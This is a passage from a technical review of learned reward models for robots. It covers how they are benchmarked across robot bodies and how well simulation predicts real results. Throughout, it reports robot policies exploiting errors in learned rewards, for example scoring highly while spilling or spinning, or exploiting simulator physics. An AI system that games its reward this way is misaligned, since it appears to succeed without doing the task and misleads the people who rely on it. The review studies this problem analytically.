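A test sample can also miss rare errors by chance. Suppose a reward gives the top score to one in a thousand failed attempts. A sample of 400 failed recordings has a 67% chance of containing none of these errors. A medium stick makes about 2,500 attempts in 250,000 steps. If they all failed at first in similarly varied ways, there would be a 92% chance that at least one received the top score. The algorithm would then make that behaviour more likely.

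Current robot reward models overrate bad behaviour. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three of them on videos of real robots that people had scored. The models ranked pairs of videos the same way people did 72 to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62% of the time for using tools. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. In one video, a robot poured nuts partly outside the plate, and two of the models kept raising the reward as the nuts spilled.

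Tian and colleagues blame training data that consists mostly of successes. They gave examples of failure from the same tasks to one model, which prompts GPT-5 to score frames. Written descriptions of the failures made little difference. Adding videos raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a reward for each moment of the failed video raised it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. They selected those rewards partly by using human preferences from the test data, so the gain may be smaller on new tasks. They did not train policies on any of these rewards, so the study shows errors that a policy could exploit but not how often a policy would exploit them.

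### Why the two experiments disagree

Mattson and colleagues' experiment differs from Lee and colleagues' in at least four ways, and neither group varied them one at a time. Other studies give some idea of which of these differences matter.

Lee and colleagues compared versions of a single model, whose errors probably shrank together during fine-tuning, whereas Mattson and colleagues compared methods that go wrong in different ways. The table from Tien and colleagues supports this explanation. Within a task, giving one method more data generally raised both accuracy and success, but across tasks an accuracy of about 0.96 went with 5% success on Reacher and 44% on feeding. The half-cheetah was an exception to the pattern within tasks. Its accuracy on validation data rose from 0.971 to 0.993 and then 0.997, while success rose from 40% to 65% and then fell to 33%.

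The timing of the reward may also matter. Lee and colleagues' model gives one score per attempt, with a maximum of 5, so no behaviour can score higher than a finished task. X-MAGICAL's learned rewards are given at every step, so a policy that reaches an overrated scene can stay there and keep receiving too much reward until time runs out. Adding up a recording's rewards can also hide mistakes in the middle. *RoboValue* warns that good scores for outcomes or for steady forward progress can conceal wrong values in between. A direct test would compare giving the same learned reward at every step with giving it only for the final frame.

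The starting policy has the most direct evidence behind it. Lee and colleagues began with a diffusion policy already trained on demonstrations. A diffusion policy produces actions by gradually refining random noise. Their algorithm adjusts only the noise, which tends to keep behaviour close to what the policy has already learned. Mattson and colleagues trained their policies from scratch, with random exploration. Gleave and colleagues saw how much the starting policy can matter when they ran the state-only version of AIRL in the maze. The policy that learned alongside the reward scored −5.4, but a new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward scored −27.3. In the altered maze, where Fu and colleagues had reported near-perfect transfer, a new policy scored −22.7, against −6.6 with the true reward.

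The change of body looks like the weakest explanation for the mismatch. XIRL trained on mixed videos had a tau of 0.61 for the held-out medium stick and between 0.57 and 0.69 for the three bodies it had learned from. The other methods showed no consistent drop, and all the failures Tien and colleagues found occurred without a change of body. But the medium stick is the easiest body to transfer to, and Mattson and colleagues trained policies only on that body. Training the short stick on the same six rewards would show whether the mismatch also occurs with a body the rewards were learned from.

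### When offline accuracy is enough

Offline accuracy is enough to judge a reward that is used only to score recordings, for example to pick the best demonstrations from a large collection. The test recordings then resemble the ones it will score, and no policy learns to exploit the reward's errors.

Accuracy is a reasonable way to choose between versions of one reward model, provided that earlier policy training on the same task and body has confirmed that more accurate versions train better policies. The case for using it is stronger if the policy starts from good demonstrations and receives one limited score per attempt. Even then, accuracy only ranks the versions and doesn't predict how often the robot will succeed.

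Offline accuracy is not enough to show that a reward transfers to a new body, and a low score does not justify discarding a new method untried. XIRL-Buckets would have scored below the goal classifier on accuracy alone. The experimenter has to train a policy on the held-out body, and can then repeat the accuracy test on attempts recorded during that training to make it more informative. If tau is 0.8 on the original recordings and 0.2 on the new ones, the policy has moved into situations where the reward is unreliable.

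When a policy fails, it helps to compare its score under the learned reward with a competent policy's, as Tien and colleagues did. If the failed policy scores higher, as it did for the spinning arm, the reward is wrong. If the competent policy scores higher, the training probably fell short, as with the half-cheetah and the largest dataset, where the learned reward gave the expert 816 and the trained policy 191. In X-MAGICAL this check takes almost no extra work, because the policy that recorded the gripper's demonstrations is already available.

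A successful policy is also limited evidence for a reward, because it tests the reward in only one setting. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. With that reward, an agent behaves perfectly if it can reach A but goes to C, the worst of the three, if it can't. A held-out body may be unable to reach outcomes that the demonstrators could, so recordings of second-best outcomes, such as two blocks delivered and one jammed in a corner, are worth including in the offline test.

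## Testing large reward models on many robots

XIRL learns a reward for a single task, so a second task needs new videos and a new encoder. A large reward model takes a written instruction along with the video, which lets one network score many tasks. Developers usually start from a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web, then fine-tune it on videos of many robots. In principle, an engineer with a new robot could use such a model without recording any demonstrations.

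Three benchmarks from 2026 test these models on recordings of many robots. They use real images and far more tasks than X-MAGICAL, but it is much harder to tell which of their test bodies are new to the model.

### What "new body" means for a large model

When Zakka and colleagues held out the gripper, their encoder had learned only from ImageNet photographs and videos of three sticks, so the gripper was certainly new to it. Large reward models are trained on much more data. Liang and colleagues built Robometer by training the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on about a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. A robot missing from those recordings may still appear in Qwen3-VL's web data, since pictures of commercial arms are common online. The makers of proprietary models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol describe their training data only in broad terms, so outsiders can't check which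 robots it includes.

If a reward model's training data included the test robot, a good score doesn't show that the reward transferred to that robot. The overlap isn't a problem for an engineer who only needs a working reward, because a model trained on data from the robot may judge its behavior more accurately. A robot may also count as new in a benchmark only because most of the benchmark's own recordings show a different robot.

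### RoboRewardBench holds out tasks but not robots

Lee and colleagues built RoboRewardBench from 2,831 recordings of 14 types of robot, and people checked every label. Models rate each attempt on the 1-to-5 progress scale used in the Robomimic tests.

Most of the recordings come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of successful demonstrations from many laboratories. Lee and colleagues created failures from these by cutting videos short or pairing them with instructions the robot had not carried out. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf. The other 1,000 recordings come from RoboArena, where people scored real policies, many of which failed. RoboArena uses only one robot platform, so the benchmark has almost no real failures from the other robots.

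The 22 models had mean absolute errors between 0.665 and 1.607. For comparison, always guessing 3 would give an error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common. The best model was RoboReward 8B, which Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on 45,072 scored examples. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691.

The errors behind these averages vary widely between subsets. RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.394 on recordings of a two-armed xArm robot, more than twice its average. Gemini 3 Pro's error was 0.37 on one set of pick-and-place recordings and 1.491 on a set where the robot moves objects without grasping them. Each subset has its own robot, tasks, camera and room, so the benchmark can't show how much of the difference comes from the robot.

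Lee and colleagues split the data by task description, so no description appears in both training and test, but the same robot can appear in both. Testing the model on a new body would require retraining it without one robot's recordings, as in X-MAGICAL.

In one experiment relevant to transfer, they trained the smaller 4B model without the artificial failures, so all the failures it saw came from RoboArena's one platform. The error on RoboArena barely changed, going from 0.806 with the full data to 0.797, but the average error across the benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450. The model therefore learned little from failures on one robot about failures elsewhere. But the artificial failures were also of a different kind, so the change of robot may not be the main reason.

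### A WidowX arm trained on the reward

Lee and colleagues also used RoboReward 8B to train a real WidowX arm on two tasks that the reward model had not seen. The starting policy had learned from WidowX demonstrations. It practised each task for 6,000 steps, or at least 86 attempts, and received one score at the end of each attempt. Success rates over 20 trials were:

| Reward used in training | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
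|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgement of success | 75% | 90% |

This goes further than X-MAGICAL in one respect, because a physical robot improved by training on a learned reward. With so few trials, the remaining gap to human rewards is uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval is 30 to 70% for 10 successes out of 20 and 53 to 89% for 15 out of 20.

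The result is weaker evidence of transfer between bodies. Lee and colleagues describe the tasks and settings as new, but not the arm. Open X-Embodiment includes WidowX recordings, so the reward model had probably learned from this kind of arm. In X-MAGICAL's terms, the experiment is closer to a same-embodiment test with a new task.

### Three robots that Robometer had not seen

Robometer scores every frame of a video. Liang and colleagues trained it to predict progress in successful videos, where a frame halfway through counts as 50%. They also trained it to pick the better of two videos, which let them use failed attempts without labeling the progress in each frame. In some pairs, the worse video was a successful one with part of the action played backwards.

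They tested on new data recorded in six unfamiliar scenes at three institutions. The data covers six embodiments, counting human hands as one, and they say three of the six were absent from training. They name two of those three, the Trossen and the SO-101. The third must be the Koch arms, because human hands, the Franka and the xArm are all listed in the training data.

| Test robot | Recordings listed | In Robometer's training data |
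|---|---|---|
| Franka Panda | 328 | Yes |
| xArm | 36 | Yes |
| Pair of Koch arms | 150 | No |
| SO-101 | 30 | No |
| Trossen | 27 | No |

By this count, only 207 of the 571 robot recordings (36%) show a robot that Robometer had not trained on, so an average over the whole set would mostly measure performance on familiar robots in new scenes. The exact share is uncertain because the paper's numbers conflict. The text gives a total of 976 recordings, and its description of the SO-101 data adds up to 180, not 30.

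Across these scenes, Robometer ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts with a Kendall's tau of 0.64, against 0.50 for RoboReward 4B.

Liang and colleagues also trained policies for the SO-101, the closest any of the three benchmarks comes to the held-out test. They combined expert and poor demonstrations of two tasks, scored them with Robometer, and used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from fixed recordings without new attempts. On average, the resulting policies succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative, which was either a sparse reward or RoboReward.

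This is evidence that a reward can be useful on a robot missing from its robot data. But the policy's training data included expert SO-101 demonstrations, and the policy was never trained on the reward by trial and error, so it had little chance to find behaviour that Robometer overrates. For each reward, Liang and colleagues also trained with several discount factors and reported the best checkpoint, which tends to inflate success rates.

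On the Trossen, Robometer was used to select useful clips from unlabelled recordings. A policy fine-tuned on those clips succeeded 4.5 times as often as one fine-tuned on clips chosen by the best alternative method. The reward only filtered data, and no policy was trained to increase it. Online reinforcement learning with Robometer's reward did raise success from 20% to 85% on one task with a Franka, but the Franka was a familiar robot.

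### How RoboValue changes the robot

*RoboValue* is the only one of the three benchmarks that deliberately repeats the same tasks with a second robot. It has 15 simulated tasks and 20 real ones, such as putting pens in a holder or laying a table, all for robots with two arms. People controlled the robots remotely to record 2,792 test attempts.

| | Standard robot | New robot |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Two ARX arms | Two UR5e arms |
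| Real world | AgiBot Genie02 | Two ARX arms |

The same ARX arms count as standard in simulation and new in the real world. "New" describes a robot's role in the benchmark, and most of the models weren't trained on the benchmark's recordings of either the standard or the new robot. For some models, the labels may even be reversed. Robometer's training data includes the UR5, a close relative of the "new" UR5e, but the description of that data doesn't mention ARX. The training data also includes over 200,000 recordings of the AgiBot G1, from the same maker as the Genie02.

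Each main score is the average of a simulated result and a real one, so it can hide a disagreement between them. Even the separate results would not isolate the effect of simulation, because the simulated and real tests switch between different pairs of robots. Using the same two robots in both would make the comparison much clearer.

### Three ways to measure progress

Value-order correlation (VOC) measures whether a model's scores rise over the course of a successful attempt. If the model gives scores v₁, …, v_N at times t₁, …, t_N, then

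VOC = ρ(v, t)

where ρ is the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the scores with the order of the times. Suppose a robot sweeps three blocks and the model gives scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Only the second and third scores are out of order, and VOC is 0.9. *RoboValue* multiplies its results by 100, so it would report this as 90. Liang and colleagues also report VOC, but they use the ordinary Pearson correlation, so the two sets of figures are not interchangeable.

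VOC has two weaknesses. It uses only successful videos, so it can't show whether a model recognises failure. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer without comparisons between videos, its VOC in the unfamiliar scenes was 0.93, almost the same as the full model's 0.94, but its Kendall's tau was 0.31, compared with the full model's 0.64. A model can also get a perfect VOC by raising its score steadily with time, whatever the robot does.

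Cycle-VOC exposes that second problem by playing a successful video forwards and then backwards as one continuous clip. The scores should rise in the first half and fall in the second:

Cycle-VOC = ½ [ρ(scores going forwards, rising order) + ρ(scores going backwards, falling order)]

A score that simply rises with time gets 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, so its Cycle-VOC is 0. A model that responds to the scene gets close to 1. Robometer's training included reversed videos, which probably helps it on this metric.

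Memory-VOC uses the same formula as VOC, but on tasks where the same scene recurs at different stages. In one task, the robot opens three drawers and then closes them, so the finished scene looks like the starting one. XIRL's reward could not handle this task because it depends only on the current image, so it would give the starting scene nearly the maximum reward. A model needs memory of which drawers the robot has already opened. A score that just rises with time also gets a perfect Memory-VOC, so a high result means little unless Cycle-VOC is high too.

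The benchmark also measures success accuracy, which is how often a model gives a successful attempt a higher final score than a failed attempt at the same task. Ties count as errors, which probably explains why RoboReward 8B scored only 31.3, below the 50 expected from guessing. It has only five possible scores, so it must often give both attempts the same one.

### Success transferred better than memory

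The table gives scores on the standard robot, then on the new one. Flora is an open reward model from Nvidia, and TOPReward uses the probability that a vision-language model answers "True" when asked whether the task is complete.

| Model | Success accuracy | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 → 90.3 | 98.5 → 98.6 | 96.2 → 96.5 | 89.8 → 78.0 |
| Flora | 90.0 → 91.5 | 94.2 → 93.4 | 83.4 → 85.5 | 90.5 → 81.9 |
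| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.6 → 89.0 | 93.3 → 93.0 | 88.5 → 88.2 | 52.2 → 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.1 → 90.8 | 84.4 → 86.4 | 81.4 → 83.8 | 55.6 → 48.0 |
| Robometer | 81.3 → 85.4 | 86.1 → 86.8 | 89.4 → 90.0 | 2.4 → −7.6 |
| TOPReward (32B) | 59.8 → 71.1 | 93.6 → 93.8 | 25.3 → 54.4 | 90.7 → 92.7 |

On both robots, the leading models recognised success about equally well and their scores followed forward and backward motion to a similar degree, but their Memory-VOC fell by 8 to 12 points. TOPReward's high Memory-VOC is misleading, because its low Cycle-VOC on the standard robot implies that its scores mostly kept rising while the video ran backwards.

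*RoboValue* concludes that recognising success transfers more easily than keeping track of earlier progress. Results in altered scenes support this for two models. With the standard robot but different lighting, surfaces and clutter, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 88.7 on Memory-VOC and Flora scored 93.7. Their losses with a different robot therefore seem to come from the robot itself, or from something that changed with it, such as the camera view.

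The size of the loss is less certain, because Memory-VOC depends on only two simulated tasks and six real ones. The two halves count equally, so each simulated task determines a quarter of the score. If GPT-6.1 Sol had lost 47 points on one simulated task and none elsewhere, its overall score would have fallen by the same 12 points. A designer who wants to study memory across bodies should use more such tasks and report the result for each.

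A model that scores many tasks must also follow the instruction, which was not an issue in X-MAGICAL. The benchmark tests this by using the same successful video and changing a detail of the instruction, such as asking for exactly three pens in the holder instead of all four. A model passes if its score rises more with the correct instruction than with any of the four altered versions, so guessing would succeed about 20% of the time. Flora passed on 69.5% of videos with the standard robot and 68.4% with the new one. Robometer passed on only 29.3% and 28.6%, so its weakness in following detailed instructions has little to do with the robot.

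### Why some scores rose on the new robot

Robometer's success accuracy rose from 81.3 to 85.4 on the new robot, and 13 of the 17 models tested without demonstrations improved. It would be strange if unfamiliar arms were easier to judge. A more likely explanation is that the two sets contain different kinds of recording. *RoboValue* gives the full breakdown for the simulated pen-holder task:

| Kind of attempt | Standard robot | New robot |
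|---|---|---|
| Success in the usual order | 15 | 10 |
| Success in another order | 40 | 0 |
| Error, then successful correction | 15 | 0 |
| Error, then failed correction | 15 | 0 |
| Error left uncorrected | 15 | 10 |

The benchmark includes attempts to correct a mistake only in its recordings of the standard robots, not the new one, so it can't show whether a new body makes models worse at judging them. These attempts are probably the hardest to judge, because a successful one contains an error and a failed one contains a lot of activity that looks useful. Even GPT-6.1 Sol lowered its score in only 48.4% of failed corrections once the failure was visible.

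The new robot's set is also small, so chance can change the results a lot. For the pen holder, it has 100 pairs of successful and failed attempts, compared with 2,100 for the standard robot. A program that produced random numbers had a success accuracy of 52.3 on the standard robots and 41.9 on the new ones, although its expected score is 50 on both. Models that score near 90 should vary less, but a rise of four points is still weak evidence.

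The researchers could make a fairer comparison without new recordings by recalculating the standard robot's scores using only successes in the usual order and uncorrected errors. They could also compare the new robot's scores with the standard robot's scores in altered scenes, because both sets have the same mix of attempts in the published breakdowns. On that comparison, 15 of the 17 models had higher success accuracy with the new robot. A new robot seems to have been easier for these models than changes in lighting, surfaces and clutter.

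### What one demonstration adds on each robot

*RoboValue* also tested some models that received one demonstration per task, always from the standard robot. This comes closer to testing whether a reward transfers between bodies, because the experimenters know which body supplied the demonstration. The most useful results are for ProcVLM, a model that estimates progress through a list of subtasks. The researchers tested it as released and after fine-tuning on the demonstration.

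Both versions scored the same recordings, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the difference between the two sets. The table gives the gain from the demonstration in points. "Matching the task" is the share of successful videos for which the correct instruction scored higher than the instructions for all other tasks.

| Measure | Gain on the standard robot | Gain on the new robot |
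|---|---|---|
| Success accuracy | 20.8 | 17.3 |
| Matching the task | 39.7 | 17.2 |
| VOC | 40.3 | 32.7 |
| Cycle-VOC | 43.8 | 39.0 |
| Memory-VOC | 14.2 | 6.0 |

The demonstration helped on both robots, but more on the standard robot, which had supplied it. Over 80% of the gain carried over to the new robot for success accuracy, VOC and Cycle-VOC, but less than half did for matching the task and Memory-VOC. The two versions of another model, VLAC, also gained more success accuracy and VOC on the standard robot, but more Memory-VOC on the new one.

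This is a better measure of transfer than the raw scores, which alone would suggest that nothing was lost: ProcVLM's success accuracy after fine-tuning was 83.0 on the standard robot and 84.0 on the new one. The comparison still can't separate the effect of the robot's body from that of its cameras, which are mounted on its head and wrists and so change with the body.

### From scoring recordings to training a body

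Unlike X-MAGICAL, these benchmarks can test whether a reward works with real camera images, dozens of tasks, written instructions and, in RoboValue, robots that make mistakes and try to correct them.

But most of the newer evidence comes from scoring recordings, whereas X-MAGICAL trains the held-out body on the reward. RoboValue trains no policies. The WidowX and Franka experiments did train robots, but on bodies that were probably or certainly in the reward models' training data, and the SO-101 policy learned only from fixed recordings. The six rewards tested on the medium stick showed that offline accuracy can diverge widely from policy performance when an agent starts from scratch. A success accuracy of 90 on recordings of a UR5e therefore doesn't establish that a UR5e would learn the task from that model's scores.

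The simulated half of *RoboValue* could be used to test whether a learned reward transfers between robot bodies. Its tasks run in the simulator Isaac Sim and have explicit success criteria. An experimenter could freeze Robometer, train the ARX and UR5e arms separately on its scores, and use those criteria to judge both arms. Training each arm on a hand-written reward as well would provide a control.

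That test would still use a robot the model had trained on, since the UR5 is in Robometer's training data. A simulator can solve this problem too. A designer could generate a new arm, as Parakh and colleagues did for AnyBody, but do so after the reward model's training had ended. The model could not have trained on recordings of that exact arm, and the designer could measure how closely the arm resembled the robots in any training data the model's developers had published.

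## What a simulated result says about real robots

Suppose a held-out gripper sweeps successfully in 80% of simulated attempts when trained with reward A, and in 60% when trained with reward B. This is evidence that A is the better reward for this gripper in this simulator. Readers often take such a result to support two larger claims: that A would also beat B on a real gripper, and that A would train a real gripper well.

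Suppose reward A beats reward B in simulation. If real success were 20% with A and 10% with B, the ranking would hold, but neither reward would be much use. If it were 80% with A and 85% with B, A would train a good robot even though the ranking was wrong. An engineer deciding which reward to try first needs the ranking to hold, but one deciding whether to rely on a learned reward at all needs to know the real success rate.

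### What a simulator provides for free

A simulator resets the scene instantly, gives the policy exact positions, scores every attempt without error, and runs as many attempts as the experimenter wants. It also renders clean images and simplifies contact between objects. A real robot has none of these advantages, and losing each one affects a learned reward differently.

Resets and unlimited attempts mostly save time. The gripper in X-MAGICAL trains for 500,000 steps, or about 5,000 attempts. At eight commands per second, a real gripper would have to move for over 17 hours. If a person took 30 seconds to put the blocks back after each attempt, resets would add almost 42 hours. Comparing two rewards with five seeds each would then take about 590 hours. A reward that needs this much practice is impractical on hardware even if it favours exactly the right behaviour.

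Researchers can shorten the practice by starting from a policy that already has some skill, as Lee and colleagues did with their WidowX arm. Careless resets can inflate the reward. If a reset leaves two blocks in the zone, a reward based on distance to the goal starts near its maximum, and the policy receives reward for progress it did not make.

Without exact positions, a tracking program has to estimate where the objects are. *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for teaching robots from human videos, shows how this can fail with Point Policy, a method that follows marked points on each object. Once the robot had put a toy into a box, the camera could no longer see it, and the tracked points could drift to unrelated parts of the image. Point Policy never put all three toys in the box, even when it had placed the first one correctly. A reward computed from tracked positions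 would have the same errors, so the rewards in X-MAGICAL that use object positions would lose part of their advantage over rewards that use images.

Real robots have no perfect scorer, so a person or a detector has to judge each attempt, and their errors make the final comparison less accurate. If the judge wrongly classifies 10% of successes and 10% of failures, true success rates of 75% and 50% will appear as 70% and 50%. An experimenter who uses a second learned reward as the judge takes a bigger risk, because both rewards may overrate the same behaviour.

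Real images also vary in ways that simulated ones do not. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of real robot set-ups. Octo-Base, a policy trained on real images, had a success rate of 0% with the simulated arm's original colours and 29.3% with one version recoloured to match the real arm. They then wrapped a real arm in gift paper and confirmed that Octo-Base was more sensitive to the arm's appearance than another policy, RT-1-X. A reward computed from images could be just as sensitive. If the light changes between morning and evening, a reward that uses a frozen encoder may score the same scene differently during a single training run.

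Contact is simplest in X-MAGICAL, where rigid shapes slide on a flat plane. Real blocks can tip over, roll away or jam under a finger. A reward computed only from images doesn't penalize force, so a policy that rams the blocks into the zone may earn full reward in the simulator but damage a real gripper. Li and colleagues also cite earlier navigation research warning that policies trained in a simulator may exploit its imperfections. A policy can therefore fail on a real robot because of the simulator's physics, even when the reward is correct.

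### Measuring agreement between simulation and reality

To check a simulator's rankings, researchers measure the success of several policies in both settings and compare the two lists. Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and Sᵢ its simulated success rate, with means R̄ and S̄. The Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs lie to a straight line:

r = Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[ Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² ]

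The Spearman rank correlation uses only the order. If dᵢ is the difference between policy i's two ranks and there are N policies without ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [N(N² − 1)]

Li and colleagues point out weaknesses in both Pearson's r and rank correlation. Pearson's r is lower when simulated and real success rates are not linearly related, even if the simulator ranks every policy correctly. It can also change a lot because of noise when the policies have similar real success rates. Rank correlation doesn't account for whether two policies ranked in the wrong order differ in real success rate by one percentage point or by fifty.

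Their alternative, Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV), weights each mistake by its real cost. For every pair of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. For pairs in the right order it is zero. MMRV takes each policy's largest violation and averages these over all the policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ, where vᵢⱼ = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the order of i and j is wrong, and 0 otherwise

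The best possible value is 0. The same formula works for learned rewards if each success rate belongs to the policy that the reward trained. For example:

| Reward | Real success | Simulated success | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The simulator wrongly ranks B above A, and their real success rates differ by 0.25. It ranks C correctly against both. MMRV is therefore (0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or about 0.17. An engineer who trusted the simulator would choose B, whose real success rate is 25 percentage points lower than A's.

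Pearson's r is high on the same numbers, at 0.85, mostly because C is bad in both settings. Spearman's ρ is 0.5, and would still be 0.5 if A's real success were 0.51 instead of 0.75. MMRV would then fall below 0.01, because the ranking mistake would hardly matter.

Pooling results from several tasks or bodies can hide mistakes too. Suppose two rewards have real success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 on a long stick, and 0.1 and 0.2 on a gripper. In simulation, their rates are 0.8 and 0.9 on the long stick, and 0.2 and 0.1 on the gripper. The simulated ranking is wrong for both bodies, yet Pearson's r over all four pairs of real and simulated rates is 0.96, because the long stick is easier than the gripper both in simulation and in reality. Computing MMRV separately gives 0.10 for each body, which reveals the error.

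None of the three measures shows how well a real robot will do. If three rewards have simulated success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and real ones of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, both correlations are 1 and MMRV is 0, even though real attempts with the best reward fail 70% of the time.

### Paired tests of policies

Most of the studies that compare simulated and real results test generalist policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Li and colleagues compared six policies on three tasks with a Google robot. Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces*, tested released policies in simulated homes and compared their scores with other researchers' results on real robots. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, built simulated copies of real scenes from video and tested five types of policy across seven tasks. *A Practical Recipe Towards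 Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators using five policies, nine tasks, 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones, and REALM was the best of the three.

Xiao and colleagues compared four methods of learning from human videos on four tasks. For each method and task, they trained one policy with simulated robot demonstrations and another with real ones, while the human videos were real in both cases. The main results were:

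| Study | Pearson r | Spearman ρ | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, SIMPLER | 0.92 | – | 0.056 |
| Kim and colleagues, picking only | 0.96 | 0.98 | – |
| Ranawaka and colleagues | 0.91 | – | 0.018 |
| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, REALM | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| Xiao and colleagues, with human videos | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.060 |

The correlation of 0.96 reported by Kim and colleagues covers only picking up objects, for which they had 752 real tasks from RoboArena. The correlations for opening and closing things such as drawers were also positive, but they were based on fewer real attempts and had wider error bars. The real and simulated attempts also took place in different scenes, so the study is stronger evidence that average scores agree than that results agree in any particular scene.

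Kim and colleagues also found that a detail as small as the wording of the instruction could change the gap between two policies in simulation. The policy π₀ was 14 points behind its successor, π₀.₅, with some wordings, but within one point of it with wordings that were common in the training data.

### When the agreement breaks down

Simulated results that agree well with real ones for one set of policies may not do so for another. Li and colleagues measured an average r of 0.92 for SIMPLER, but *A Practical Recipe* reports only 0.40 with newer policies and its own tasks. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, also describe SIMPLER as a poor guide to recent generalist policies. One limitation is that SIMPLER pastes a fixed photograph behind the simulated objects, which does not work for the many newer policies that use a moving camera on the robot's wrist.

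PolaRiS instead reconstructs the whole scene in three dimensions from a short video scan. Jain and colleagues report an average r of 0.9, helped by briefly fine-tuning the policies on simulated images. Ranawaka and colleagues tested PolaRiS and SimFoundry without this fine-tuning and found that SimFoundry's average r was over 0.59 higher, which would put PolaRiS at about 0.3. These results are compatible, because a policy that was never trained on a simulator's images may fail in that simulator for reasons unrelated to its ability on a real robot.

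*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* supports this explanation. After light fine-tuning in REALM, the average ρ rose from 0.70 to 0.88 and MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015. Too much fine-tuning could reverse the benefit, because policies may start to memorise fixed movements.

A designer might want to adapt a learned reward to a simulator in the same way. If the added images show the held-out body, that body is no longer completely new to the reward. Jain and colleagues' fine-tuning data did not have to come from the test scene or the test task, so a designer could probably also limit the added images to the demonstrators' bodies.

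Making only part of the picture realistic may not help either. Li and colleagues compared three policies on opening and closing drawers. With no visual matching, MMRV was 0.087. Matching the background and drawer but not the robot arm raised it to 0.142, and matching all three lowered it to 0.050. The arm's physics also mattered. In a can-picking task, MMRV was 0.031 with simulated joints tuned to reproduce recorded movements, and 0.070 or 0.100 with less accurate joint settings.

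Some of these figures also rest on few policies or few attempts. On SimFoundry's three harder tasks, Ranawaka and colleagues compared three fine-tuned policies. With that few, r would exceed 0.9 about 14% of the time even if the simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed. In *A Practical Recipe*, each policy made five real attempts per task under each kind of change to the scene, or about 45 over the nine tasks. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of its measured rate is about 7 percentage points, which is too large to reliably rank policies with similar success rates.

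A simulator can also rank a policy's weaknesses in the wrong order. In the real tests of *A Practical Recipe*, unfamiliar objects reduced the policies' success the most, followed by new layouts. Of the three simulators, only REALM reproduced that order. SIMPLER had no test with new objects, and in VLA-Arena new layouts reduced success far more than new objects did. An engineer who used VLA-Arena to decide what to fix would probably have worked on new layouts, the smaller problem in the real tests.

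### Why these studies do not validate learned rewards

All the correlations above are for policies or imitation methods. They show how well a simulator ranks robots' behaviour, but a test of learned rewards adds a training stage in which each reward shapes the behaviour. The reward may score real images incorrectly, and training may produce behaviour that the reward scores too highly. Neither problem arises when researchers run a finished policy that takes no reward as input.

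*H2RBench* comes closest to covering this stage, because Xiao and colleagues trained separate policies for the two settings. Their results suggest that learning from another body can make a simulator less reliable. MMRV rose from 0.014 when the methods used only robot demonstrations to 0.060 when they also used human videos. On the bowl-stacking task, it rose from 0.042 to 0.171.

Most of that increase came from one method, AMPLIFY. Without it, MMRV with human videos was only 0.007. AMPLIFY relies on predicting smooth motion. A motion planner produced the simulated robot demonstrations, while people steered the robot for the real ones. A reward method that does well with X-MAGICAL's machine-made demonstrations might likewise fall behind other methods when people provide the demonstrations.

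Xiao and colleagues' survey of related benchmarks includes RoboTube, which focuses on learning rewards from human videos. They mark it as having no quantitative comparison between simulated and real performance.

Li and colleagues also tried ranking the six policies by how closely they predicted the actions in recorded demonstrations, which requires no robot or simulator. This gave an average r of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.375, far worse than running the policies in SIMPLER. Letting a policy act in an imperfect simulator can therefore be much more informative than checking it against recordings. The same is probably true of learned rewards, because training a policy on a reward exposes errors that offline accuracy misses, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

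### How far XIRL and X-Sim went

When Zakka and colleagues published XIRL, they had not yet trained a policy on a real robot, but they hoped to try it after the COVID-19 pandemic. In their State Pusher experiment, the encoder was trained on real images and then used on simulated ones. Using a reward learned in X-MAGICAL on hardware would require the opposite transfer, from simulated images to real ones.

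The only results reported for the pen videos in X-REAL are plots of the learned reward, showing one success and one failure for each of two embodiments, a bare hand and a grabber tool. In the grabber's failure, the pens landed outside the second cup and the reward ended low. This is evidence that the reward can detect some failures in real images, but four attempts are too few to estimate how often it is right.

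The real-robot tests of Yang and colleagues and *RoboValue* likewise stopped at scoring recordings.

Dan, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *X-Sim*, went further by training policies on a reward taken from human videos and then running them on a real arm. The method works in four steps:

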